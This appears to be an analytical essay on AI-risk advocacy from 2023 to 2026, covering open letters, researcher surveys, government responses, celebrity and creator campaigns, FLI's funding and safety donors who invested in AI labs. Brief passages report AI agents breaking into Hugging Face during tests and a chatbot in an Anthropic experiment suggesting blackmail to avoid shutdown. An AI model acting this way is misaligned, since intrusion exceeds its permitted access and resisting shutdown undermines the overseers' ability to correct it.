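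Researchers took the underlying problem more seriously than the public alarm. Russell argues that advanced AI will give people what they ask for rather than what they want. In the same survey, 54% said this argument points to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But researchers did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. About 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The statement may still have made researchers more willing to say what they believe in front of colleagues, which an anonymous survey does not measure.

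By December 2024 the median estimate for extinction had doubled to 10%, while the average had risen only to 18.3%. A few changed answers can double the median, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and AI Impacts had noticed in 2022 that the median was close to the dividing line between 5% and 10%. Researchers had also seen another year of new models and expected human-level AI five years sooner, which explains the increase better than the one-sentence statement published 19 months earlier.

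Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey, and only 10% did in 2024. Those most worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, although Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates. The exact probabilities are not very reliable in any case. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The trend between surveys is more reliable because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same.

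### What governments did, and when

Britain announced its £100 million taskforce on the most capable AI models in April 2023, so the May statement cannot have caused it. The March letter, which asked for public money for safety research, could have, but a government seldom plans and approves £100 million of spending within a month. More likely, officials were already working on the taskforce when the letter appeared, and the letter gave them a reason to hurry or to talk more about danger.

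The American executive order on AI came at the end of October, and Britain's summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park came at the beginning of November. Both followed the two letters, but they also followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and rival systems from Google and Anthropic, and any government might have wanted a policy on those. The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, writes in *Big bang, low bar* that officials in the White House and Downing Street had discussed existential risk before the summit. The letters may have put the subject on their agenda, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

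The clearest trace of influence is in a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that she repeated the words of the May statement in September 2023. It adds that an American government document from 2016 and a Commission document from 2021 did not mention the collapse of society among the risks of AI. The statement at least gave von der Leyen her wording, although progress in AI might have led politicians to talk about catastrophe sooner or later.

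Some politicians signed the May statement, including the American congressman Ted Lieu and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. Others remained sceptical. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, disinformation and other immediate problems. A Lords committee did accept that it could not rule out catastrophic risks.

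Governments spent money, held a summit and changed how they spoke about AI, but none imposed the proposed moratorium. Publicity about nuclear winter had similar results in the 1980s, though research budgets were much smaller then.

### The charge of an industry strategy

Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings served the AI companies' interests. In his account, tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 protected their business by calling for more research into harms that scientists had already found, while AI executives talk about harms that have not happened yet. In 2023 the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. He argues that talk of extinction made these problems look small and suggested that only the people who built such powerful machines could control them. Kayser-Bril points out that von der Leyen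 mentioned extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules American companies had designed.

This is a reasonable suspicion about the company heads who signed in May. Their signatures committed them to nothing, and calling a product powerful enough to end civilisation can be a form of advertising. An executive who wanted that advertising would sign whether or not he thought the danger was real, so his name should hardly change anyone's estimate of it, much as Thiel's money did not change Karnofsky's. But Kayser-Bril also notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of accidents. Most companies seem to expect that frightening people will hurt business, and an AI executive who believed the same would expect his candour to hurt his own.

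The theory fits the March letter badly. The letter asked for new regulators, independent audits and liability for damage, which a company trying to escape regulation would not normally request. It also said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make decisions about AI. A pause could still have suited a company that wanted time to catch up with GPT-4, and Musk was starting an AI company that year. Bengio and most of the other academics had no such commercial interest.

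Kayser-Bril also wrongly attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organised it, and university scientists top its list of signatories. Hassabis spoke in 2011 at an Oxford conference where Bostrom circulated his manuscript, long before DeepMind had a product that a regulator might restrict. Company heads could well have been sincerely worried and also pleased that their worries were good publicity. Kayser-Bril does not think they planned it together in secret. He finds it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

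The executives' later conduct is more informative than their signatures. An executive who fears extinction should accept binding rules even when they cost the company money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms, but doubts that their influence comes from the extinction debate.

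### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

The signatories may have been sincere and still have done harm. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Big bang, low bar*, Price replies that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence people should need before they look into it. That is a good reason to study extinction, but it does not settle whether attention to extinction takes attention away from biased algorithms and deepfakes.

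The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms assumes that such talk changes something, such as how much investors put into AI or which dangers newspapers cover, and that this change reduces efforts against those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each step. For example, it suggests a simpler explanation for the investment, that ChatGPT attracted the money and also made people more worried about catastrophe. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, this would not necessarily stop anyone from dealing with the harms of existing systems.

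Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the argument that concerns individuals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The researchers compared how concerned people were about each kind of risk.

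Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large drop in concern about present harms would almost certainly have shown up. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

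AI researchers gave similar answers in autumn 2023, after a year of headlines about extinction, when Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern various scenarios deserved. Of those surveyed, 86% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. The figure for false information was still 83% in December 2024, while fewer than half gave such answers about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study in which only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry, though a person can worry mostly about something else and still think extinction has a 10% chance of happening.

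Institutions may behave differently from individuals, because a reader can worry about two things at once, but a summit has limited time and a ministry has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The House of Lords warned policymakers about this kind of distraction.

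Europe is a partial test, because von der Leyen spoke of extinction while the AI Act was still being negotiated. The European Union adopted the act the following year, so the warnings did not derail it, although they may have affected how negotiators spent their time. Comparing the budgets and staff that governments devoted to addressing present harms before and after 2023 would provide better evidence.

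The experiments also suggest that the letters probably made the public more worried, since news reports about them resembled the catastrophe headlines. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see where they fit into the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have a professional interest in better messages, but their conclusion fits what Hoes and Gilardi found people already cared about.

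### What became of the pause

No company paused, and Kayser-Bril says that none of the executives who called for the moratorium kept to it. The pause FLI asked for, like B612's telescope, would have been almost worthless if only partly achieved. A single company that stopped training would have lost ground to its rivals without making the world much safer, so each had a reason to wait for the others. Thirty thousand signatures could not solve this problem, because hardly any of the signatories controlled a leading lab.

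Researchers did not clearly support a pause either. In autumn 2023, 35% of those surveyed said that slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower". Many of the 35% might still have accepted a six-month pause, since it would slow five years of progress only somewhat. By December 2024 the two sides were level at 34%, and the share choosing "much slower" had risen to 9%. Far more researchers wanted more safety research (72%) than wanted slower progress.

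In September 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies called for a slowdown. FLI's 2023 letter probably contributed little to this. By then OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. FLI had meanwhile stopped asking for a six-month pause, and in 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence.

### Crying wolf

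An early alarm may make people ignore a later one. Companies have trained many systems more powerful than GPT-4 since March 2023, and none has destroyed civilisation. Readers who took the letter to mean that the next model would be catastrophic have good reason to think less of its signatories.

How much trust a scientist loses when a disaster he warned of doesn't happen depends on what listeners think he predicted. Suppose a listener thinks a scientist is equally likely to be trustworthy or an alarmist whose warnings mean nothing. If she thought he was warning of a 5% chance of disaster within two years, two years without one should lower her trust in him from 50% to only 49%. Ten such periods would still leave it at 37%. But if she thought he was predicting disaster with 90% probability, two years without one should reduce her trust to 9%.

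Neither text gave a date or a probability for disaster. The signatories of the March letter asked whether people should risk losing control, and objected that nobody could show the next systems would be safe. Careful readers therefore had little reason to feel misled. But most people saw only a headline, and a demand for a six-month halt could easily suggest that disaster was imminent.

*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post went viral on 9 September 2026. This suggests that the 2023 letters had not used up people's patience with such warnings. However, Hiscott and Hendrycks write for the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May statement, so they are not neutral judges of whether such warnings work. AI was also far more capable by 2026, which may have made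 people listen despite the earlier alarm. The letters would have been more likely to discredit later warnings if progress had stalled after GPT-4, because the signatories would have had to explain several uneventful years.

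## Royals, actors and video creators in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, signed a call for a ban on superintelligence. A year later, more than 60 video creators asked their audiences to support a global slowdown in AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the open letters of 2023, were also behind most of this publicity, but they were now trying to reach voters rather than experts.

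For about ten years, rich donors had mostly funded efforts to urge elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and started the research group Palisade, came to think the field had plenty of research on how AI could evade human control but too few people who could explain it. The experiments on celebrities partly support his view, since famous people seem better at getting attention than at changing minds. Their involvement only helps, though, if a lack of attention was holding the cause back.

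### A ban with two conditions

Harry and Meghan signed a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The prohibition would have no time limit, unlike the six-month pause proposed in FLI's 2023 letter, but it would not cover ordinary AI products. Stuart Russell, who also signed, wrote that it was not really a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

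The second condition makes public opinion part of the demand. If most people oppose superintelligence, on FLI's terms nobody should build it, even if scientists think it is safe. This gives FLI a reason to run polls and recruit famous people. It did not have that reason in 2015, when it mainly wanted AI researchers to do different research.

Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* names signatories including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the musician will.i.am and a former chairman of America's Joint Chiefs of Staff. FLI recruited Bannon and another conservative commentator, Glenn Beck, to try to appeal to Trump's supporters while the president's staff were trying to reduce limits on AI.

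Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, probably did not get their opinions from the same people, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement between Hawking and Musk, who advised the same institutes. But FLI chose Bannon and Rice because they disagree about other things, and readers do not know how many people turned FLI down. They cannot tell from a list of fifty famous names whether the organisers asked 60 people or 5,000.

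Some of the entertainers also had their own reasons to dislike AI. About 800 writers, artists and musicians, including members of R.E.M., backed a separate campaign against companies that train AI on their work without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*. A musician can sincerely oppose superintelligence while caring mostly about copyright. This explanation does not fit will.i.am, who uses AI in his music.

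Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told reporters that he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the American government stepped in. An actor can help by making it more respectable to oppose the technology, even if nobody thinks he understands it. Tegmark also wrote to the heads of the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign.

By November 2025, 50,000 people had signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety. FLI's 2023 letter has 31,810 signatures. Celebrity support may explain the difference, but so may two and a half more years of progress in AI. Signing a statement also takes almost no effort, so neither number measures how many people would do anything else for the cause.

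### Thirty-three principles

FLI also backed a much longer text in March 2026, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The prohibition on superintelligence is one of its 33 principles, which are grouped under five headings. Others cover off-switches, AI monopolies, addictive chatbots, personal data and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. The declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories.

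The length of the list made it easier to build a coalition. A teachers' union could join because of the principles on children, and a church group because of those on family and faith, without either having to believe that AI might cause extinction. *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* (Cuthbertson, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America among the supporters. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation, supported only the "spirit" of the principles and added eight demands of its own about workers.

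It is therefore hard to tell how much the declaration supports AI safety work in particular. A union that signed to protect jobs may do little to stop a company from building superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 had the opposite fault to the list, since it named a danger but no policy.

The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry, according to Cuthbertson. This protected them from the charge that talk of catastrophe is advertising by AI companies. But the declaration's website now lists Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who moved to Microsoft in 2024, among its four most prominent signatories, so the exclusion was either incomplete or temporary.

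The campaign group Ekō ran a petition for the general public. It had 340,000 signatures by early September, about a third of its target, according to Ekō's *The Human Statement*. Signers asked for AI that serves people and that people can understand and override. Very few people would object to this, and it is much weaker than the declaration's ban, so the 340,000 signers can't all be counted as supporters of a ban.

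### Vitalik Buterin's unexpected fortune

FLI could afford all this because of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency. In 2021 its creators sent a large share of the tokens to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, without asking him. They wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper.

Buterin sold what tokens he could and gave $50 million to GiveWell. He then split the rest between FLI and CryptoRelief, which used part of its share for medical infrastructure in India. He expected FLI to raise $10 million to $25 million from its half because there were so few buyers. According to his March 2026 account, retold in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026), FLI raised about $500 million.

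InfluenceWatch cites higher figures for the gift, $660 million from the headline of a 2024 Politico report and $665 million from another report. These are probably estimates of what the tokens were worth when FLI received them, while $500 million is probably what FLI got by selling them. Even $500 million is 50 times Musk's 2015 gift to FLI and more than six times what the three main AI safety funds gave in 2023.

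The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on marketing and communications. One donor supplied 99% of its revenue, almost certainly the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million and has FLI's executive director on its board. The foundation probably holds much of what remains of Buterin's gift, since part of the gift serves as an endowment and FLI itself had only $5.7 million in assets.

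FLI's funding is extremely concentrated in one donor, Buterin, but this does not give him much power. He attached no conditions to the money and has no part in FLI's decisions, according to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. FLI also refuses donations from AI companies and governments. At its 2025 rate of spending, $500 million would last almost 11 years even without investment income, so FLI would not have to please another donor during that time.

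FLI does not even have to please Buterin. He had supported a plan that covered all major existential risks, and he publicly complained that FLI had switched to cultural and political campaigning. He said FLI justified the change by citing the speed of AI progress and the need to counter AI companies' lobbying. Buterin called one of its methods, building safeguards into AI models and gene-synthesis machines, "very fragile" because people can get around them. He feared that campaigners would respond by trying to ban open-source AI, and eventually by helping one supposedly good company dominate the world.

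That last step is far from anything FLI has asked for, and the declaration explicitly opposes AI monopolies. Buterin praised the declaration for uniting people across political and national divides. His stronger objection is that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from restrictions, though these agencies may be among the most dangerous users of a technology. His complaint is evidence that FLI is independent of its donors. That independence also means a donor who gives without conditions can end up paying for a campaign he would not have chosen.

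### Buying an audience

In February 2026, FLI started an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. The campaign's $8 million budget was more than FLI's entire marketing budget for the previous year. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs) describes two of the one-minute advertisements. One asks whether children will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates, and the other appeals to the "hands" that built America. Neither seems to mention extinction. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

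ControlAI, a British campaign group, paid video creators who already had an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel received a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show *SciShow* received 1.8 million.

The difference partly reflects how small ControlAI's own channel was. A regular viewer of *SciShow* would have watched that week's episode whatever it was about, so ControlAI was paying to choose the subject. This may still be worth a lot, because such viewers are unlikely to look for a video about AI risk. Shakira could not have the advantage of reaching people like them in the UNICEF experiment.

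Whether it was good value depends on ControlAI's fee, which is not public. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Chen and Abramovitch roughly estimated the cost-effectiveness of other channels. They calculated viewer-minutes by multiplying a video's views by its length and the share of it that people watched. They then weighted the viewer-minutes by how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the rater agrees with that message.

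| Way of buying attention | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| Good AI safety channels, after weighting | 150 to 300 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement, after weighting for a mostly American audience | 24 |
| Paying people the average global wage to watch | 10 |
| Promoting an existing video on YouTube | 8 |

On these figures, good channels are far cheaper than advertisements, but the result depends heavily on the weights. A ten-minute video that cost $100,000, got a million views and held people for a third of its length would yield 33 viewer-minutes per dollar. Chen and Abramovitch gave the audience of Rational Animations, an animated channel, a weight of 4, and that of Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber, a weight of 12. With the other weights at 1, the same video would score about 130 with the Rational Animations audience and 400 with Miles's.

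The underlying data were also poor. One creator replied that the estimates undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated his costs by a factor of three. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. He also thought FLI's podcast had about 1 million views, not the 17 million credited to it. Rational Animations' spending had been estimated at $3.5 million, but it said it had spent $4.4 million. At least $2.8 million of that came from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, so donors had been paying for AI safety videos well before 2025. Chen's own organisation, Manifund, has funded some of the videos and may promote more.

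If ControlAI's paid video lasted ten minutes and people watched a third of it, the 1.6 million views came to about 5.3 million viewer-minutes. At the unweighted advertising price above, buying that much viewing time through YouTube advertisements would cost about $640,000. The collaboration was a bargain if the fee was much lower than that and a minute of a creator's video is worth at least as much as a minute of an advertisement.

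Creators do not necessarily agree with their sponsors. Hank Green, who runs *SciShow*, said in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he takes several views seriously. On his personal channel, he has interviewed critics of AI hype. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Green also interviewed one of them there without sponsorship. That interview is better evidence than a sponsored video that he finds the subject important, because creators might accept sponsorship for a video about almost anything.

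### Training new celebrities

Some AI safety groups tried to create their own celebrities. FLI has funded 30 projects through its digital media programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time was about AI's effects on society.

In July 2026 nearly 60 creators moved into a former Berkeley hotel for a month-long camp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded. They lived there rent-free and had to post a short video every day or leave. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the organisers tried hard to convince the creators that the videos did not have to be about AI. The organisers hoped some of them would become famous on their own terms, and one said, "If we ever need to call on them, then we can."

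This is a slow and risky investment, since hardly anyone who posts short videos becomes famous, and those who do may not want to help. But the organisers had a sensible reason for it. Tyler Alterman, one of the participants, thought that a star with no connection to the subject, such as the singer Ariana Grande, would alienate many of her fans if she suddenly took it up. The advertising experiments similarly found that celebrities do better when they have an obvious connection with what they endorse.

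### Team Human

The largest creator campaign began on 3 October 2026. Its signatories state that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it" and call for a global slowdown through international agreements. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* proposes that governments track the specialised chips used for advanced AI and set up an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

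The campaign's founders are Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos on the channel Species. The Center for AI Safety supports it and promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human says nobody paid the creators to sign. However, the centre has separately sponsored videos on AI safety, which creators must label as sponsored, according to Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026). Viewers can tell which videos the centre paid for, but would have to look further to learn whether a creator who signed had also taken its money.

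The 300 million subscriptions come from fewer than 300 million people, because many people subscribe to several of the channels. Four channels account for about half of the total, and the largest, run by the engineer Mark Rober, has 83.1 million. Many subscribers never see a particular video, and some are too young to vote. If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, Team Human would have about 300,000 signatures, slightly fewer than Ekō had by September.

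The creators gave different reasons for joining. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines mentioned the AI agents that hacked a real company in July. Lindsay Nikole said she had signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos said she had signed because of misinformation. A slowdown might help with all three concerns, but a government could also respond to Nikole and Hoyos with rules on data centres and deepfakes that did nothing about superintelligence.

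The Center for AI Safety's other events that autumn were similarly broad. It held a retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators and media executives, and a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes. According to the center, the winner was a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. A song about creating something we can no longer control came third.

Passionate creators should still be more effective than people reading a script. In the Indonesian vaccine experiment, a celebrity's message spread much further when she posted it as her own. Many Team Human creators made videos about their own worries, which suits how people share things online, even if it leaves viewers with several different ideas of what the problem is.

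### What the polls show

The Pro-Human campaign polled 1,004 likely American voters on 19 and 20 February 2026, asking them to choose one statement from each opposing pair. Eighty percent chose human control with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Sixty-nine percent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until somebody proved it safe.

Team Human cites a September poll by the progressive research firm Data for Progress in which 68% of voters supported a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The declaration, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical in May, the July hacking incident and several warnings from inside AI companies all came between these polls. If the questions were comparable, these events together hardly changed public support for a ban.

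The two polls were not very comparable, because a pause goes further than a ban on one future technology, and support for it might have started lower. With samples of about 1,000, a change of up to four percentage points could also be due to chance. The February poll is not a clean baseline either, because it came four months after the superintelligence statement and at least nine days into FLI's advertising campaign. Both polls preceded Team Human, so they don't measure the effect of its videos.

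Most voters appear to have supported strict rules before most of this publicity, but their support may not have been very strong. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. A campaign could make people care more without changing how many tell pollsters they support strict rules. To detect this, a pollster would have to ask the same people before and after a campaign which issues might change their vote, and compare those who had seen the videos with those who had not.

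ControlAI says that more than 100 members of the British parliament, from several parties, support its calls for stronger safeguards. Such support is closer to political influence than video views are. The group's own YouTube channel had about 8,000 views, so direct lobbying is a more likely explanation for the support than its audience there.

### The shift of mid-2026

In the summer of 2026, some people in the AI industry began calling for a slowdown. Celebrities had been asking for something similar since October 2025 and may have had some influence, though the timing alone doesn't show it.

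The timing favours a different explanation. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident seemed to have caused widespread alarm inside and outside the AI companies. The same month, AI company employees published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 of them had signed by 6 October. In September, the heads of some leading companies joined in.

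The employees were worried about competition and about AI taking over AI research. They asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI, including ways to verify compliance. Their request was more technical and more cautious than the prohibition FLI sought, and most of them presumably knew the subject better than any actor. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted companies to coordinate, and said they might need an antitrust waiver to do so.

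The celebrity statement had been public for nine months before any of this happened, with no visible effect on the companies. Team Human began after the shift, so it cannot have caused it. It also began four days after Trump and six AI companies published the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and outside assessments. Trump had recently called claims about AI risk a "hoax", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

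The earlier campaigns may still have helped in ways that are hard to see. An executive who proposes a slowdown might take less political risk when both Bannon and Rice have called for a ban. But the break-in gave staff and executives an immediate reason to worry.

The creators and the break-in are partly complementary explanations for what the public came to think. Most people do not read incident reports, but the maker of Joseph's Machines told his 7.7 million subscribers why he had signed. The break-in gave the creators something concrete to talk about, and they could tell people who would otherwise have missed it. Judging their contribution would require knowing how many of their viewers had already heard about the break-in.

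### The benefits and costs of a broad coalition

Supporters of the new approach think politicians will find it harder to ignore a cause with backers in every party. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, says AI is the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders are "fighting for the same thing". Cross-party support also makes voters less likely to reject the cause because of who endorsed it, as Republicans did with the two candidates a liberal group had supported.

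Creators can also reach people whom AI safety groups have mostly ignored. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who mostly posts about AI and jobs, says women make up about 70% of her audience. CJ the X, a video essayist who has advised MIRI, told its staff in a rant that "everyone hates you guys". If that is even partly true, an outsider whom people trust will reach the public better than a well-informed insider.

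Critics worry that seeking a larger audience will distort the message. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views, but the new title was a much more frightening summary of the same experiment. Creators who compete for views will be tempted to make similar changes, and viewers who later read the paper may feel misled.

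The new approach can also make AI safety look silly. One of ControlAI's collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". At the Berkeley camp, Transformer's reporter went to a "torture potluck" where visitors queued to be waterboarded. The organisers say they learned about it only afterwards. Reading that article would not increase a sceptical official's respect for the research.

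Popular videos can lend experts' authority to claims the experts never made. *Zebras all the way down*, a post on fromjason.xyz, accuses Green of using the 2023 extinction statement to make warnings about AI seem legitimate, although the statement does not explain what the threat is. The accusation is unfair if Green only wanted to show that serious people are worried. But viewers could easily take the statement's signatures as support for everything else in a video.

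Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks the money on both sides has already polarised AI safety. In her view, policymakers now see it as something to embrace or to push back against, as the Trump administration does. She also thinks AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. The coalition's breadth has not prevented the polarisation, perhaps because Bannon and Beck do not control White House policy.

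The coalition's members may also want to stop campaigning at different points. If Congress protected children from manipulative chatbots and made AI companies liable for harm, many of the parents, teachers and church leaders would have most of what they wanted. FLI would then have to persuade them to keep campaigning against a technology that does not exist yet, and could no longer rely on the grievances that brought them in.

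## Donors who own or run AI companies

Several donors to AI safety work also funded AI companies. Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, two of the Singularity Institute's largest donors, invested early in DeepMind. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in the same year that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded the grants he funded. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Critics argue that getting rich people interested in AI risk made AI arrive sooner. These companies have also made some of their own people rich enough to become the largest donors to AI safety work.

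### How warnings could speed up AI

Anyone arguing for AI safety work has to explain that AI could become extraordinarily powerful. Some people who hear this fund research on the dangers, while others decide that if somebody is going to build such a technology, it should be them. They start or invest in an AI company, their rivals work faster to keep up, and everyone has less time to make the technology safe.

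This only counts against the people who gave the warnings if the new company sped AI up by more than its staff and money would have done elsewhere. The extra speed must also have done more harm than the company's caution prevents. Suppose a cautious company has a probability *q* of being the first to build superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe is *c* if it gets there first and *r* if a rival does, and the haste it causes adds *d* to the risk in either case. The company makes the world safer if

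*q* × (*r* − *c*) > *d*.

If *q* is 30%, *r* is 10% and *c* is 6%, the company's caution lowers the risk by 1.2 percentage points, so the company does more good than harm only if the haste adds less than that. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People who want to start an AI company have a motive to believe that their own *c* would be low.

### DeepMind

DeepMind's leaders and the Singularity Institute's donors knew some of the same people. Demis Hassabis and Nick Bostrom, for example, attended the same Oxford conference in 2011. But this overlap does not show that fear of AI led to DeepMind. If Thiel mainly liked ambitious technology, as Holden Karnofsky suspected, he might have backed a promising AI company without ever hearing of AI risk. Fear of AI is more likely to have motivated Tallinn, who had already looked for a rebuttal to the institute's ideas and failed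 to find one.

DeepMind would probably have found other investors before long. Google was buying AI companies so eagerly by 2014 that it would gladly have hired the same researchers directly. Interest in neural networks had also started to revive several years earlier. The two donors might have brought DeepMind's results forward a little, but they probably did not change the industry's direction.

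### OpenAI and xAI

The charge is much stronger in OpenAI's case. Musk would have had little reason to help set up a non-profit rival to Google without the fears about AI he had voiced the year before. Concern about AI risk also motivated Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI.

OpenAI's researchers could have found work at Google or Facebook, so some of its discoveries would have come anyway. But in 2022 it released ChatGPT, which drew in investors and pushed other companies to release rival systems. An established company with a profitable search engine might have waited longer to release a similar chatbot, so OpenAI probably sped up the commercial race, though nobody can tell whether by months or years.

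Musk founded another AI company, xAI, in 2023, the year he signed FLI's call for a six-month pause. Advocates of AI safety deserve less of the blame for xAI. By then ChatGPT had shown that AI could make a great deal of money, which is reason enough for an entrepreneur to enter the business. Musk also did not need anyone else's donation to start the company.

### Anthropic's first investors

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021, with early money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so ordinary investors had less reason to risk large sums on a new AI lab. The founders could probably have raised money elsewhere, but perhaps later, or from people who cared less about safety.

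The early investors' money soon became a tiny part of what Anthropic had raised. The company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of its prospectus. Tallinn's entire fortune of about $900 million would have been 0.6% of the amount raised. Concern about AI risk may have decided whether Anthropic started in 2021, but it can't explain most of the company's later growth. Amazon and Google, which agreed in 2023 to invest billions, had commercial reasons to do so.

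### Whether safety-minded companies do better

Anthropic's defenders say that a company worried about AI can study the dangers in the most advanced systems, and that its precautions put pressure on rivals. There is at least one good example of such pressure. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Outside campaigners had rarely moved a leading company so quickly, although both companies have so far only made promises.

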